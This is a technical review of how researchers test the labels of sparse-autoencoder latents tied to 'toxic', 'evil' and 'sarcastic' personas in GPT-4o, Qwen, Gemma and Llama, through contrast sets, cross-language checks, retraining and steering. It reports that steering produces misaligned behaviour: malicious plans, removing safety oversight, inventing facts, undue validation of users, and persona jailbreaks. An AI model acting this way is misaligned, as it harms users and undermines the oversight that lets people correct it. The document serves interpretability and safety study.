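### Negatives for a persona label

In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) found that automatic explanations tend to be too broad. Testing a label against random inactive passages seldom reveals this. If the active passages are villains' speeches and the inactive ones are recipes and football results, "unpleasant text" will score almost as well as "toxic persona". Ma et al. instead chose inactive sentences that closely resemble the active ones. This was better at showing that a label is wrong, and it exposed biases in existing methods.

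For a persona label, the most useful comparisons would be harmful text with no character and harmless text with a distinct character. Three possible labels for GPT-4o's latent #10 then lead to different predictions:

| Passage | "Toxic persona" | "Harmful content" | "Distinct character" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A villain threatens a hostage | active | active | active |
| An encyclopedia entry describes a massacre | inactive | active | inactive |
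| A cheerful innkeeper welcomes guests in a novel | inactive | inactive | active |
| A weather report | inactive | inactive | inactive |

The researcher should choose these passages by their content before looking at the activations. A test that takes its active passages from the latent's strongest examples may omit the massacre and so fail to show that the latent is active there.

Suppose, for example, that the latent responds to all harmful content, and that 90% of the harmful passages in an ordinary test feature a villain. A perfect scorer using the label "toxic persona" would accept 90% of the active passages and reject all the inactive ones, giving the label a score of 0.95. "Harmful content" would score 1. A researcher might not notice from such a small gap that the first label was wrong. On a test with 50 passages of each kind in the table, the scorer using "toxic persona" would accept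 only half of the active passages, and the label's score would fall to 0.75, while "harmful content" would still score 1.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) used a similar approach to study reasoning in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they picked the 100 latents that best separated reasoning from ordinary text, then inserted a few of each latent's strongest tokens into text that contained no reasoning. This raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the latents, depending on the combination, though these percentages include latents with small effects.

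The researchers tested 248 of the remaining latents with passages written by Gemini 3 Pro. For each latent, Gemini wrote text that contained no reasoning but used the style that seemed to activate the latent, and reworded real reasoning while keeping its meaning. None of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning latent. The standard was strict. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three counterexamples of each kind, so a latent that tracked reasoning well but imperfectly could also have failed. The researchers limit their conclusion to latents selected in this way, and say that reasoning may be spread over many latents.

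Both tests would suit latent #10. A researcher could insert "killing" and "attackers" into an article about gardening, and could rewrite a villain's threats in polite language without changing the plan. If the label "toxic persona" is right, the latent should be inactive on the gardening article and active on the polite threats. The latent's activity on the mildly worded Harry Potter passage is encouraging, but OpenAI chose that passage as an illustration, so it can't replace a systematic test.

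### False alarms when a latent is rare

Most scoring tests use a much higher share of active passages than ordinary text contains. Korznikov and colleagues, for example, used 50 active and 50 inactive passages for each latent. If a scorer given the label "toxic persona" accepts 90% of the active passages and wrongly accepts 5% of the inactive ones, its detection score is (0.90 + 0.95) / 2, or 0.925. In a balanced test, about 95% of the passages it accepts are active.

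Now suppose that the latent is active on only 1 text in 1,000. Among 100,000 ordinary texts, 100 are active and the scorer finds 90 of them. It also accepts 5% of the 99,900 inactive texts, which is 4,995 false alarms. Only 90 of the 5,085 accepted texts are active, or 1.8%. In general, the share of correct positive predictions is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{h\,\pi}{h\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)}$$

where h is the hit rate, f is the false-alarm rate and π is the share of texts on which the latent is active. For a latent that is active on 5% of texts, the same label would have a precision of 49%.

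A balanced test of the usual size can't show whether false alarms would outnumber correct predictions when a latent is rarely active. If the latent is active in 1 text in 1,000, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.09% for half of the positive predictions to be right. A scorer that makes no false alarms on 50 inactive passages could still have a false-alarm rate of more than 5%. Ruling out rates above 0.09% with 95% confidence would take over 3,000 inactive passages with no false alarms.

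Balanced tests are still justified because active texts are rare. A random sample of 1,000 texts would contain about one active text with which to check the label, and a scorer that never predicted activity would be right 99.9% of the time. Balanced tests are also adequate for comparing explainers if the labels differ a lot, but large differences in false-alarm rate change the score only slightly. If a second label had the same hit rate but a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, its detection score would be about 0.95 instead of 0.925, while its precision at 1 text in 1,000 would be 15% instead of 1.8%. The second label would be far more useful for predicting which new prompts will activate a persona latent.

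## Whether labels hold on new text and in retrained autoencoders

Researchers write a label from one collection of text and then rely on it for new prompts, other languages and versions of the model that have had more training. Studies of latents in general show that a label can fit its original examples well and still mislead about other text. Wang and colleagues ran the one large test of a persona latent, on GPT-4o's latent #10. The latent did well, but the test doesn't isolate the idea of a character. Nobody appears to have retrained an autoencoder to see whether a named persona latent reappears.

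### One neuron, several meanings

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues examined which text most strongly activated neuron 221 of BERT, an early Google language model, in three text collections. The neuron appeared to have a different meaning in each collection. Across 25 neurons, they found about 2.5 patterns per neuron. They also annotated 33 random directions in the model's activation space and saw the same illusion.

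"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" attributes changes in a direction's apparent meaning between text collections partly to the text, because common collections cover only narrow slices of possible English, and partly to the geometry of BERT's activations. If similar sentences lie close together, the sentences furthest along almost any direction will share something a reader can name. In another collection, the furthest sentences are different and suggest a different name. Some directions did keep a single meaning across collections, so the illusion is a reason to check labels on other text rather than abandon them.

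Latents are probably less exposed to this problem than neurons. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026, first published in 2024), Anthropic researchers found that for 82% of the latents they sampled, no neuron in the preceding layers had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent. Labels also predicted activity significantly better for 100 random latents than for 100 random neurons. In addition, a latent is inactive on most text, whereas in any set of sentences, one will always lie furthest along a raw direction.

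But the illusion still occurs. One latent can get three unrelated labels from three collections of text, as in the earlier example of headings, attributed statements and assembly code. Van der Ben and colleagues add that the choice of collection determines which latents they can score.

*SAEExplainer* describes two labels that failed on text written to fit them. Neuronpedia labeled one latent as web development instructions, but new text on that subject didn't activate the latent at all. It responds to the programming language Dart. Another label described third-person singular verbs, but its latent responds to the word "Hates" in film titles. The paper uses both cases to show the advantage of its own explainer, so they don't indicate how common such failures are.

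Some labels also fit text from outside the dataset they came from. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a Llama latent whose label came from a dataset of AI answers with unsupported claims. The label also fitted the latent's strongest examples in pretraining text. GPT-5, given only the label, predicted the latent's activity on 24 new cases with a correlation of 0.67. Those cases came from the original dataset, so the evidence that the label transfers is limited to a reading of the pretraining examples for this one latent.

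### The same sentences in Serbian

*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) uses Serbian to change the text without changing its meaning. People write Serbian in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a simple rule converts one into the other without loss. Karne took 300 professionally translated sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian. Each version had a paraphrase and an unrelated text of similar length, for a total of 3,600 texts. Native speakers checked the paraphrases and corrected them where necessary.

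The latents themselves capture a good deal of meaning across languages. Karne measured the overlap between the latents active on two texts by dividing the number active on both by the number active on either. In Google's Gemma 3 27B, the overlap averaged 0.39 for an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, 0.13 for unrelated sentences, and 0.73 for Serbian sentences that differed only in alphabet.

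Karne then selected latents that were active on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase of a sentence, and whose Neuronpedia labels described content and not spelling or grammar. Such a latent should also be active on the other versions of the sentence. The table shows how often it was not:

| Layer (of 62) | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
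|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

On unrelated sentences, the same latents were inactive 77% to 96% of the time, so they do respond to content. The English and Russian figures are low partly because Karne chose latents that work in those languages, so the paper treats the gap to Serbian as an upper bound. This selection doesn't bias the comparison between the two Serbian alphabets. At layer 53, latents missed the Cyrillic version 1.35 times as often as the Latin one, with a 95% range of 1.23 to 1.48. The gap also widened with depth in two smaller Gemma models. Karne's explanation is that the model learned Serbian Cyrillic less well because it is rare on the web. That fits the order of the columns, but the study didn't test it by changing the training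 data.

It is less clear that these figures measure labels. The miss rate depends only on whether the latent is active, not on the label's wording. Labels are used only to choose which latents to include, and the ratios were much the same without that filter. So the table mainly shows that latents respond less reliably to a meaning when it appears in a rarer form. At layer 53, labels from Claude Sonnet and from Gemini Flash Lite led to nearly the same ratio, 1.35 and 1.36, which Karne also takes as a sign that the failure lies in the latents.

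To check the labels, Karne read 60 of the misses by hand. In 92% of them, the label at least partly described the latent's strongest examples. But the labelled concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the missed sentences.

These two groups of misses mean different things. One latent labelled "airport" was active on a sentence about Timbuktu's airport in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic-script Serbian. The label names the right concept, but the latent does not activate on it in every script. Another latent, labelled "emergency preparedness", had the same pattern of activity on a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands. That sentence contains nothing about preparedness, so the latent's inactivity in Cyrillic-script Serbian is consistent with the label, and its activity in the other versions shows that the label is incomplete. Karne classed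 about four in ten misses as this second kind, but the sample of 60 leaves a wide margin of error and Karne was the only judge.

Karne may also have raised the miss rates by recording activity only on the last token of each sentence, since a latent that was active on "airport" in the middle would count as a miss. Word order differs between languages, but not between the two Serbian alphabets.

The 300 sentences come from news, educational and travel writing, and none was chosen to test personas. Some persona latents do work outside English. One of the strongest chat examples for GPT-4o's #55, "sarcasm in fiction", is a German conversation about fast aircraft in which the user seems to mock the assistant's answer. But German is common on the web. Anyone who wanted to use #10 to monitor a chatbot for toxic behaviour in Serbian would need to test it in Serbian first, because the latent could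 respond more weakly there and its English label would not show this.

### Persona jailbreaks

Wang and colleagues noticed that latent #10 was strongly active on jailbreaks in real chats, and suspected that it responds especially to jailbreaks that give the assistant a new persona. They tested this on 15,000 prompts from a different jailbreak collection and 15,000 harmless instructions, using OpenAI's o3-mini to identify the persona jailbreaks. For each prompt, they took the latent's highest activation on any token and measured how well this value separated the groups.

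Their measure, AUROC, is the same quantity as the AUC of a detection test, except that here the latent's activations rank the prompts and o3-mini supplies the correct answers. It is the area under a curve that plots the share of persona jailbreaks flagged against the share of other prompts flagged by mistake. A prompt is flagged if its peak activation is above a threshold, and both shares rise as the threshold falls. The area equals the chance that a random persona jailbreak has a higher peak than a random prompt from the comparison group. If three persona jailbreaks have peaks of 9, 6 and 4 and two other prompts have peaks of 5 and 1, the persona jailbreak is higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

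Latent #10 scored 0.96 against harmless prompts and 0.93 against other jailbreaks. The 0.96 is not very informative, since a latent for any kind of harmful request could also reach it. The 0.93 is much better evidence because both groups are jailbreaks. Wang and colleagues also tested a specific guess on a large new collection, a useful check that researchers seldom do for persona latents.

However, the new collection is fairly similar to the old one. Both contain jailbreaks that real people wrote and shared, and popular ones probably appear in both, often in many slightly altered copies. The result therefore shows that the pattern holds for jailbreaks of this sort, but not how #10 behaves on novels, customer complaints or political speeches.

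A bigger problem is the question put to o3-mini, which was whether a prompt contains instructions to adopt an "atypical and transgressive" persona "which is described in detail". A prompt has to meet several conditions to get a yes, and the latent could be responding to any of them. A kindly librarian with a long biography is a character but would get a no. The test therefore can't distinguish a latent for characters from one for explicit permission to break rules, because the second might score just as well.

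The demand for detail also favours long prompts, which have more tokens on which a latent can activate strongly. If every token had an independent 1% chance of strongly activating some latent, regardless of the text's topic, a 50-token prompt would contain a strong activation 39% of the time, and a 500-token prompt 99% of the time. Wang and colleagues don't report a comparison between prompts of equal length. Length alone is unlikely to explain a score of 0.93, but it could explain part of it.

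They also report no human check of o3-mini's answers to this question. If o3-mini tended to answer yes for anything vulgar or threatening, a latent for toxic language would look like a latent for personas. Random mistakes are not a concern, because they would tend to lower the score.

The comparisons suggested earlier, with harmless characters and with harmful content that involves no character, would fix most of this if the prompts were also the same length.

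### From the base model to the chat model

Wang and colleagues trained their autoencoder on activations from the GPT-4o base model, then applied it to chat-trained versions. They did this because they thought the representations that matter for generalisation probably form during pretraining. But a label based on the base model's activations might still be wrong for a chat-trained version, even on the same text.

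Several groups have tested whether autoencoders survive this move. They usually replace the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measure how much worse the model becomes at predicting text:

- In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024), the loss rose by 0.863 in the base version of Gemma 2 2B and by 0.886 in the chat version, a very small difference.
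- Kissane and colleagues reported in *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* that autoencoders from the base model worked about as well as purpose-built ones on the chat versions of Mistral-7B and a small Qwen model, but failed on the first Gemma 2B.
- *DLM-Scope* (2026) found good transfer in Dream-7B, which generates text by a different process called diffusion, at every layer tested except the deepest.

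GPT-4o's autoencoder takes its input from the middle layer, where transfer to the chat model usually works. That evidence is favourable, but it concerns only how well an autoencoder reconstructs activations. Some latents can change meaning in the chat model even when reconstruction is good.

"Assistant persona" may be a good label for latent #−1 in the chat model but a poor one in the base model. On web documents, the latent seemed to represent "explanatory content", while in chats it peaked where the assistant's turn begins. Both descriptions could be right if chat training linked the assistant to a latent that previously represented explanatory prose.

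An autoencoder trained on the base model also can't have a latent for a concept that appeared only in chat training. It would have to represent the concept with a combination of existing latents, and researchers might then label one of them as if it represented the whole concept. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) mention earlier reports of concepts with no direction in the base model. Crosscoders, which are trained on both models together, can give such a concept its own latent.

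Wang and colleagues acknowledge that longer fine-tuning might require crosscoders. They expected an ordinary autoencoder to be enough in their case because they compared GPT-4o before and after a brief fine-tuning. That is a good argument for the step from GPT-4o to its misaligned versions, but it hardly applies to the step from the base model to GPT-4o, which involved much more training.

The labels for #10 draw on web text in the base model and conversations in the chat model, so both the model and the text differ. Running both models on the same passages would separate the effects of the two. If #10 were active on the same villains in both models, the label could safely be used for both. Arditi and Chen avoided the problem by training autoencoders directly on chat models. They also found latents for villains, sarcasm and jailbreaks, which is some evidence that such latents do not result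 from the mismatch.

### Retraining the autoencoder

An autoencoder's training starts from random weights, and different starting weights produce different latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025) showed that the differences can be large. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) studied which latents reappear across runs. They trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 latents each on the same activations from layer 7 of GPT-2, changing only the starting weights. They counted a latent as reappearing in another run if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the direction of any latent in that run.

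On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Roughly half of the latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of runs, while 8% to 10% were unstable and reappeared in at most 5%. The paper's tables give slightly different figures for this setting. Longer training reduced the unstable share at first, but it levelled off at about 8%.

The labels of stable and unstable latents differ clearly:

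| | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|
| Label contains "substring" | 38.9% | 11.3% |
| Label contains "phrase" | 4.1% | 32.0% |
| Typical label | the substring "wr" at the start of words | words related to peace and calmness |
| Average share of tokens on which the latent is active | 0.18% | 0.44% |

The two rows on wording cover only labels with a detection score above 0.7. Perfect detection scores were 4.5 times as common among stable latents as among unstable ones. Given only the labels of a balanced sample of 100 latents, GPT-5 correctly classified 88 as stable or unstable. Removing stable latents damaged the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

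A label can score highly even when its latent is unstable, so retraining the autoencoder reveals a problem that scoring does not. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, labels could again score highly, as in the work of Heap and colleagues, but the share of stable latents fell sharply.

This evidence makes it fairly likely that the well-known persona latents are stable, because their labels describe meaning rather than spelling and researchers picked them for their strong effects. But no study that retrained autoencoders appears to include them. Arditi and Chen repeated the fine-tuning with new random seeds but kept the same autoencoder, which Vetter and colleagues then reused. GPT-4o's autoencoder has over thirty times as many latents as the largest one in the stability study, and the effect of size on stability varied by model. At layer 4 of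 GPT-2, larger autoencoders had fewer unstable latents, while at layer 7 of a small Pythia model, the unstable share rose from 6% to 47% as autoencoder size increased.

Even a stable latent may get a different label when the autoencoder is retrained. Two latents matched at a cosine of 0.7 are about 45 degrees apart, so one could respond to sarcastic characters and the other to sarcasm in general. Gerasimov and colleagues did not test whether matched latents get the same label.

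### What a persona name refers to

A persona label can describe both the text on which a latent is active and the behaviour that results from adding its direction to the model's activations. The description of behaviour would still hold if the latent failed to reappear in a retrained autoencoder, because adding the direction has the same effect whether or not another autoencoder finds it. The description of text, such as "active on villains' speech", applies only to that latent in that autoencoder. A TopK autoencoder keeps only the most strongly activated latents, so each one's activity depends partly on what the others learned in the same training run.

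Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, provide some evidence that a persona direction can work in more than one version of a model. They took such a direction from a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 model and added it to another model that shared only its pretraining. The second model gave misaligned answers 2.8% of the time, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. The effect is real but small, and it is better evidence that the direction transfers between models than that its label is accurate.

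Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that unstable latents might survive retraining as a group. Individually they do not recur, but together they cover much the same region of activation space in every run. A toy model shows how this can happen, using 100 features in a 32-dimensional space, with 20 of the features in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost every time, but the 20 in the plane only about a quarter of the time, because many sets of directions describe a plane about equally well and each run found a different one. The plane itself was much more reproducible.

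The region that unstable latents share could justify a persona name only if it were small. In GPT-2, it has an effective size of about 450 to 500 dimensions out of 768, which is far too large for a name like "toxic persona". A researcher would have to find a region of a few dimensions that recurs and is specific to one persona.

The four sarcasm latents (#89, #31, #55 and #340) have the most similar directions of the ten, and may reflect how one training run divided up a small sarcasm region. Another run might divide it differently, with no separate latent for sarcasm in fiction. In that case, the general label "sarcasm" would hold across runs better than any of the four individual labels.

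Retraining the GPT-4o autoencoder would be expensive because its training used 136 billion tokens. The Llama and Qwen autoencoders would be cheaper to retrain five or ten times. Researchers could then find the latent in each run that most closely matches the "evil persona" latent and have an explainer label these matches without seeing the original label.

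## What steering shows about a label

The tests described so far compare a label with text. A persona name also implies that the latent's direction makes the model behave in a certain way, and steering tests this. Several groups have shown that some directions strongly affect behaviour. These results are weaker evidence for the names, because researchers usually picked the latents for the same behaviour that the names describe.

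### Choosing a strength

To steer with a latent, researchers change the activation h at each token to

$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

where d is the latent's direction and α is the strength. Raw strengths are not comparable between models. Vetter and colleagues used values of 2 to 4 for Llama and 4,500 to 8,000 for Gemma 3 27B, because the scale of the vectors differs so much. Wang and colleagues instead give strength as a multiple of the typical size of an activation at that layer. At strength 0.4, the added vector is 40% as long as a typical activation. If the two are perpendicular, this turns the activation by about 22 degrees. At 0.75, the highest strength they tried, it turns by about 37 degrees. These are large changes at every token, and the latent may rarely be that active on ordinary text.

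The same strength can also be mild for one latent and extreme for another. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports that latents with many close neighbours respond at small strengths, while isolated ones need large strengths. Steering with a crowded latent may also activate its neighbours. For example, if two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, adding one at strength 0.4 also adds 0.2 along the other. GPT-4o's four sarcasm latents have fairly similar directions, so some of the effect of steering with "sarcasm/satire" may come from "sarcasm in fiction".

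### The filter behind the ten GPT-4o latents

Wang and colleagues began with the 1,000 latents whose average activation rose most after fine-tuning. They steered GPT-4o with each one at strength 0.4, which in their experience usually changes behaviour without making the answers incoherent. They then took the 40 latents that produced the most misalignment and tried each at 15 strengths, from 0.05 to 0.75. For each latent, they used the highest strength that kept incoherent answers to 10% or less. They published the ten latents with the strongest effects.

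This filter can miss important latents. A latent that needs a steering strength of 0.6 could fail the first round, and a latent whose activation rose only a little would never enter that round. Two members of the team later acknowledged the second problem in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupré la Tour and Mossing, 2025), writing that the latents that change most need not be the ones that cause the behaviour.

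Wang and colleagues kept #10 because steering with it produced misaligned answers. They also list those answers, which are in the style of a comically evil character, as evidence that #10 is a "toxic persona". But "scathing review" and "first person narrative" were kept for the same reason, so misaligned answers can't be a reason to call one latent a toxic persona and another a narrative style.

A latent that passes the filter is more likely than a random one to be related to harm, since a latent for the names of months, for example, would almost certainly fail. But this evidence counts only once, so after selection, a researcher learns almost nothing new about what the latent represents by seeing more misaligned answers to the same prompts.

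The grading rubric may even have favoured answers that sound like a villain's, since its examples of evil include fantasies about killing people and a wish to be dictator for life or worshipped as a god. But it also counts illegal advice to the user, so a latent could meet the rubric if steering with it made the model recommend fraud in a polite, professional tone.

### What the filter did not select for

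The manner of the steered model's answers gives some evidence about whether the label is right. In one printed example, the steered GPT-4o is offered a single wish and asks for control over everyone's life and death. However, all three printed answers respond to questions that invite the model to imagine or wish for something. About half of the 44 evaluation prompts concern health, dangerous activities or unethical advice, and answers to those would be more useful for judging the label. If the latent represents a malicious character, the steered model should respond to a question about a hangover with advice meant to hurt the user, whereas if it represents violent subjects, the model might bring up killing for no reason.

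Better evidence comes from behaviour that the filter did not measure. Wang and colleagues tested the latents on a broader set of prompts and found that they have different effects:

- "Toxic persona" (#10) leads to more recommendations of illegal acts, but not to more factual errors.
- "Sarcasm/satire" (#31) can cause factual errors.
- "Sarcasm in fiction" (#55) has the strongest effect on how often answers are satirical or absurd.

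All ten latents passed the same filter, so the filter can't explain these differences. The result for #55 supports "sarcasm" especially well, because the filter probably made it harder for sarcasm latents to qualify. The main rubric puts obviously satirical answers in a separate category, which Wang and colleagues treat as incoherent. The result for #10 supports "toxic" but isn't evidence for or against "persona", since a latent for crime could have the same effect.

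Wang and colleagues got more mixed results when they steered GPT-4o with latent #10 on three tests designed for models that had learned to cheat at coding. The model became more likely to remove safety oversight and to invent facts about events after its training data ends, but no more likely to pretend that it had used tools it lacked. A toxic character might well sabotage oversight, but it is harder to see why one would invent recent news yet stay honest about its tools.

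### Suppressing misalignment

Researchers can also subtract a latent's direction from a model that is already misaligned. This tests whether the misaligned model relies on the direction, not whether the direction can make a normal model misbehave. Subtracting the direction reduced misalignment for all ten GPT-4o latents. According to the appendix, the latents were selected only by positive steering, so this result is mostly new evidence that they matter.

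Vetter and colleagues found that the latents that most strongly induced misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not consistently suppress it across models fine-tuned on medical, legal and security data. In Gemma 3, subtracting "Harmful Jailbreak Persona" lowered the misalignment rate from 35.00% to 5.42% after medical fine-tuning, but only from 25.42% to 16.25% after legal fine-tuning. If the latent stands for a harmful character, that character seems to explain much more of the medical model's misbehaviour than of the legal model's.

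Suppressing misalignment is also poor evidence for a latent's label, because very different directions can do it. Adding a Gemma 2 latent called "Polite uncertainty markers" cut the misalignment rate after medical fine-tuning from 27.50% to 1.25%. This doesn't show that the model was misaligned because it was too certain. A polite, hesitant model may simply be less likely to make threats.

Subtraction can also go too far. If a latent has an activation of 3 and the researcher subtracts 5 units of its direction, the model ends up 2 units below zero along that direction and may start to behave in an opposite way. Arditi and Chen avoided this by setting their ten latents to zero. The misalignment rate fell significantly and the answers stayed coherent, but some misalignment remained. Because they zeroed all ten at once, the result doesn't show which of the ten labels, if any, describes a cause.

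### When texts and answers suggest different names

The clearest published example of a latent with two possible names comes from Dupré la Tour and Mossing. They looked for latents that contribute to bad answers by comparing good and bad answers to the same prompts. For each latent, they estimated

$$\delta = -(g \cdot d)\,\big((a - \bar{a}) \cdot d\big)$$

Here a is the activation at a prompt token, ā is its average over many prompts, and g is the gradient of the loss, which is higher when the model assigns the answer a lower probability. The estimate δ is large if the activation is unusually far along the latent's direction d and moving it further would make the answer more probable. For example, if g · d is −2 and the activation is 3 units above average along d, δ is 6. The researchers averaged δ over tokens and subtracted the value for the good answer from the value for the bad one.

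They did this for broad misalignment and for "undesirable validation", in which a model endorses a user's beliefs when it shouldn't. The same latent ranked first in both searches. Adding its direction to models without these problems raised misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than any other latent they compared.

GPT-5 described the texts that activate the latent as "long-form political argumentation", including emotionally charged commentary, and the steered answers as "provocative, aggressive, and incendiary". A labeller who saw only the texts might have called the latent "political commentary", and readers could have predicted little about the effect of steering from that name. The researchers called it "provocative", which fits the steered answers and the top logit lens tokens, including "outrage", "screaming" and "revolt". To test whether the name also fits the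 texts, a researcher could compare the latent's activity on a calm paper about tax policy with its activity on a furious complaint about a late parcel.

The effect on validation suggests that even "provocative" is not quite right, since a provocative speaker would more naturally pick a fight with the user than agree too readily. The researchers also use "over-the-top", which seems a better name because it covers both extravagant anger and extravagant approval. It also fits tokens such as "utterly" and "embrace". A second behaviour can therefore help to choose between names that explain the first equally well. However, GPT-5 also graded the steered answers for misalignment, so any bias it has could affect both the measured effect and the description.

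Arditi and Chen named Qwen latent 129593 "cruelty / sadism" mainly because of the model's answers when steered with it. It is unclear whether the latent represents the point of view of the victim or of the person causing the harm. Claude's description of the texts mentions victims "being brutalized, restrained, or subjected to non-consensual acts", while "sadism" is a trait of the person who hurts them.

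The one steered answer they print doesn't fully support "sadism" either. It opens with a denial of any wish to harm anyone, then describes the pleasure of torture. A later line, "I am not interested in any of your sick twisted games", sounds more like a victim or a disgusted onlooker, but the threats of torture then resume. The latent could represent violent scenes in general, with the model writing lines for anyone who might be present. One way to check would be to steer the model while it writes a victim's diary. A sadism latent should make the diary writer sound cruel, while a latent for violent scenes might only make the events more graphic.

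### Labels that use both sides

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) argues that descriptions meant for steering should be based on a latent's effects on the output. The paper compares the usual method, based on activating texts, with two others. One uses the tokens closest to the latent's direction, as in the logit lens, and the other uses the tokens whose probabilities change when the latent is amplified. Combining all three gave the best results on tests of both activating text and output.

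They also found that descriptions based on output are often more abstract than those based on text. This may partly explain why persona names appear after steering. "Quotes from cruel people" describes text, and "evil character" is a natural abstraction from it. An abstract label is helpful if the latent really is that general, but it is also harder to disprove.

*From Input to Output* keeps the two descriptions separate and adds a third that explains how they are connected. Its agent tests the output description against the tokens that steering makes more or less likely:

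$$S_{\text{out}} = \frac{\sum_{v \in T^+} m_v\,\Delta_v \;-\; \sum_{v \in T^-} m_v\,|\Delta_v|}{\sum_{v \in T^+} \Delta_v}$$

T⁺ contains the tokens that steering promotes most, and T⁻ contains those it suppresses most. Δ is the change in a token's score, and m is 1 if the description covers the token and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose steering raises "cruel" by 3, "suffer" by 2 and "table" by 1, and lowers "kill" by 1.5. The description "violence and cruelty" covers every token except "table", so it scores (5 − 1.5) / 6, or about 0.58, which is above the passing threshold of 0.5. Subtracting 1.5 for "kill" penalizes the description for covering a token that the latent suppresses, as overly broad descriptions tend to do.

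The researchers tested 250 latents from Gemma 2 2B, and 215 had descriptions that passed on both sides. A language model, with review by the authors, sorted these into three groups:

| Relation | Meaning | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | both sides express the same concept | 29.3% | building materials → "mortar", "limestone" |
| Shift | different concepts with a clear connection | 63.7% | tourism → "Malibu", "Puglia" |
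| Break | no established connection | 7.0% | "progress" → "whilst", "enquiry" |

The two sides therefore differ for 70.7% of the latents, but many of the differences are mild. For example, it is unsurprising for a tourism latent to promote the names of holiday resorts. The 35 excluded latents may include more serious mismatches, though. The boundaries between the groups are also uncertain. Two authors independently classified 40 latents and agreed on 28 of them (70%), with a kappa of 0.576.

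None of these latents was chosen for representing a persona, and the study measured changes in the next token, not in whole answers. But it found that in middle layers, neither the activating text nor the logit lens reliably describes a latent's effect on the output. This is a reason to be careful with the GPT-4o names, which belong to latents from a middle layer.

Researchers could test whether persona labels based on text also fit steered answers, without repeating the circular argument. One group would label the ten GPT-4o latents from text alone. Judges who knew nothing about the latents would then try to match ten sets of steered answers to the labels. Guessing would give one correct match on average, and at least four only about 2% of the time. Since all ten latents cause misalignment, judges could succeed only if the labels captured something more specific than misalignment.

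### Random latents and closer comparisons

A large push along almost any direction might disturb a model, so researchers also steer with random latents. Vetter and colleagues tried 50 per model, drawn from the 200 whose activation had risen most. At the best coherent strength, the average misalignment rate was 0.06% for Llama and Gemma 2 and 0.20% for Qwen. With 240 answers per latent, 0.06% is about seven misaligned answers out of 12,000. Coherent misalignment is clearly not a general side effect of steering. (Vetter and colleagues also compare these latents with ones chosen by their labels, which bears on whether labels help prediction.)

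Steering with random latents can have large effects on other behaviour. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), steering with a random latent reduced refusals to nearly zero on both safe and unsafe prompts. Refusals may be easy to disrupt in many ways, while a coherent plan to enslave people needs more specific content. A drop in refusals is therefore much weaker evidence for a persona label than a rise in malicious plans, unless random latents have no such effect in the same experiment.

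Even a perfect result against random latents shows only that the direction matters, not that its name is right. For that, the comparison should be with latents that have some of the ingredients of a toxic persona but not all of them. Vetter and colleagues didn't design such a test, but their results for Gemma 3 27B come close to one:

| Latent | Text on which it is active | Highest coherent misalignment rate | Strength |
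|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful Jailbreak Persona | attempts to make the assistant evil or uncensored | 62.08% | 5,200 |
| Lethal Force Advocacy | violence, killing and justifications for it | 12.50% | 5,600 |
| Jailbreak Prompt Detector | requests to ignore rules and filters | 12.08% | 8,000 |
| Informal Expressive Register | instructions to adopt a persona, role or style | 11.67% | 5,500 |

None of the last three latents comes close to the first, though one should if a violent subject, permission to break rules or role-play were enough on its own. This is some of the best steering evidence that a "harmful persona" label captures something beyond those three features. The steered answers also fit the label, since they include cruel plans and descriptions of the model as a "harmful assistant".

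The comparison uses only one latent for each ingredient, and the first latent's direction may have more influence on later layers. "Jailbreak Prompt Detector" reached its misalignment rate at the highest strength tested, with only 2.08% of answers incoherent, so stronger steering might have produced more misalignment. The result also can't distinguish an evil character from an instruction to be evil. Repeating the comparison with several latents per ingredient, matched for how strongly they change the model's output overall, would address most of these problems.

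### Dependence on the grader

Nearly all of these rates come from a language model that grades answers. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in the ICML position paper *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, graded fixed sets of answers from fine-tuned models in different ways. The misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the grading model and on whether answers exactly at the cut-off counted. They also criticise prompts that say "I am worried it might be harmful", as Vetter and colleagues' prompt does, because this may encourage the grader to find harm.

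A difference of this size could not plausibly account for a rate of 62%, particularly since random latents in other models scored close to zero with the same grader. But it could easily reorder latents with rates around 12%, and so change which ones appear on a published list. Sarcasm latents are especially likely to be affected, because Wang and colleagues' grader can classify a harmless absurd answer as satire, while Vetter and colleagues' grader has to give it a score for alignment.

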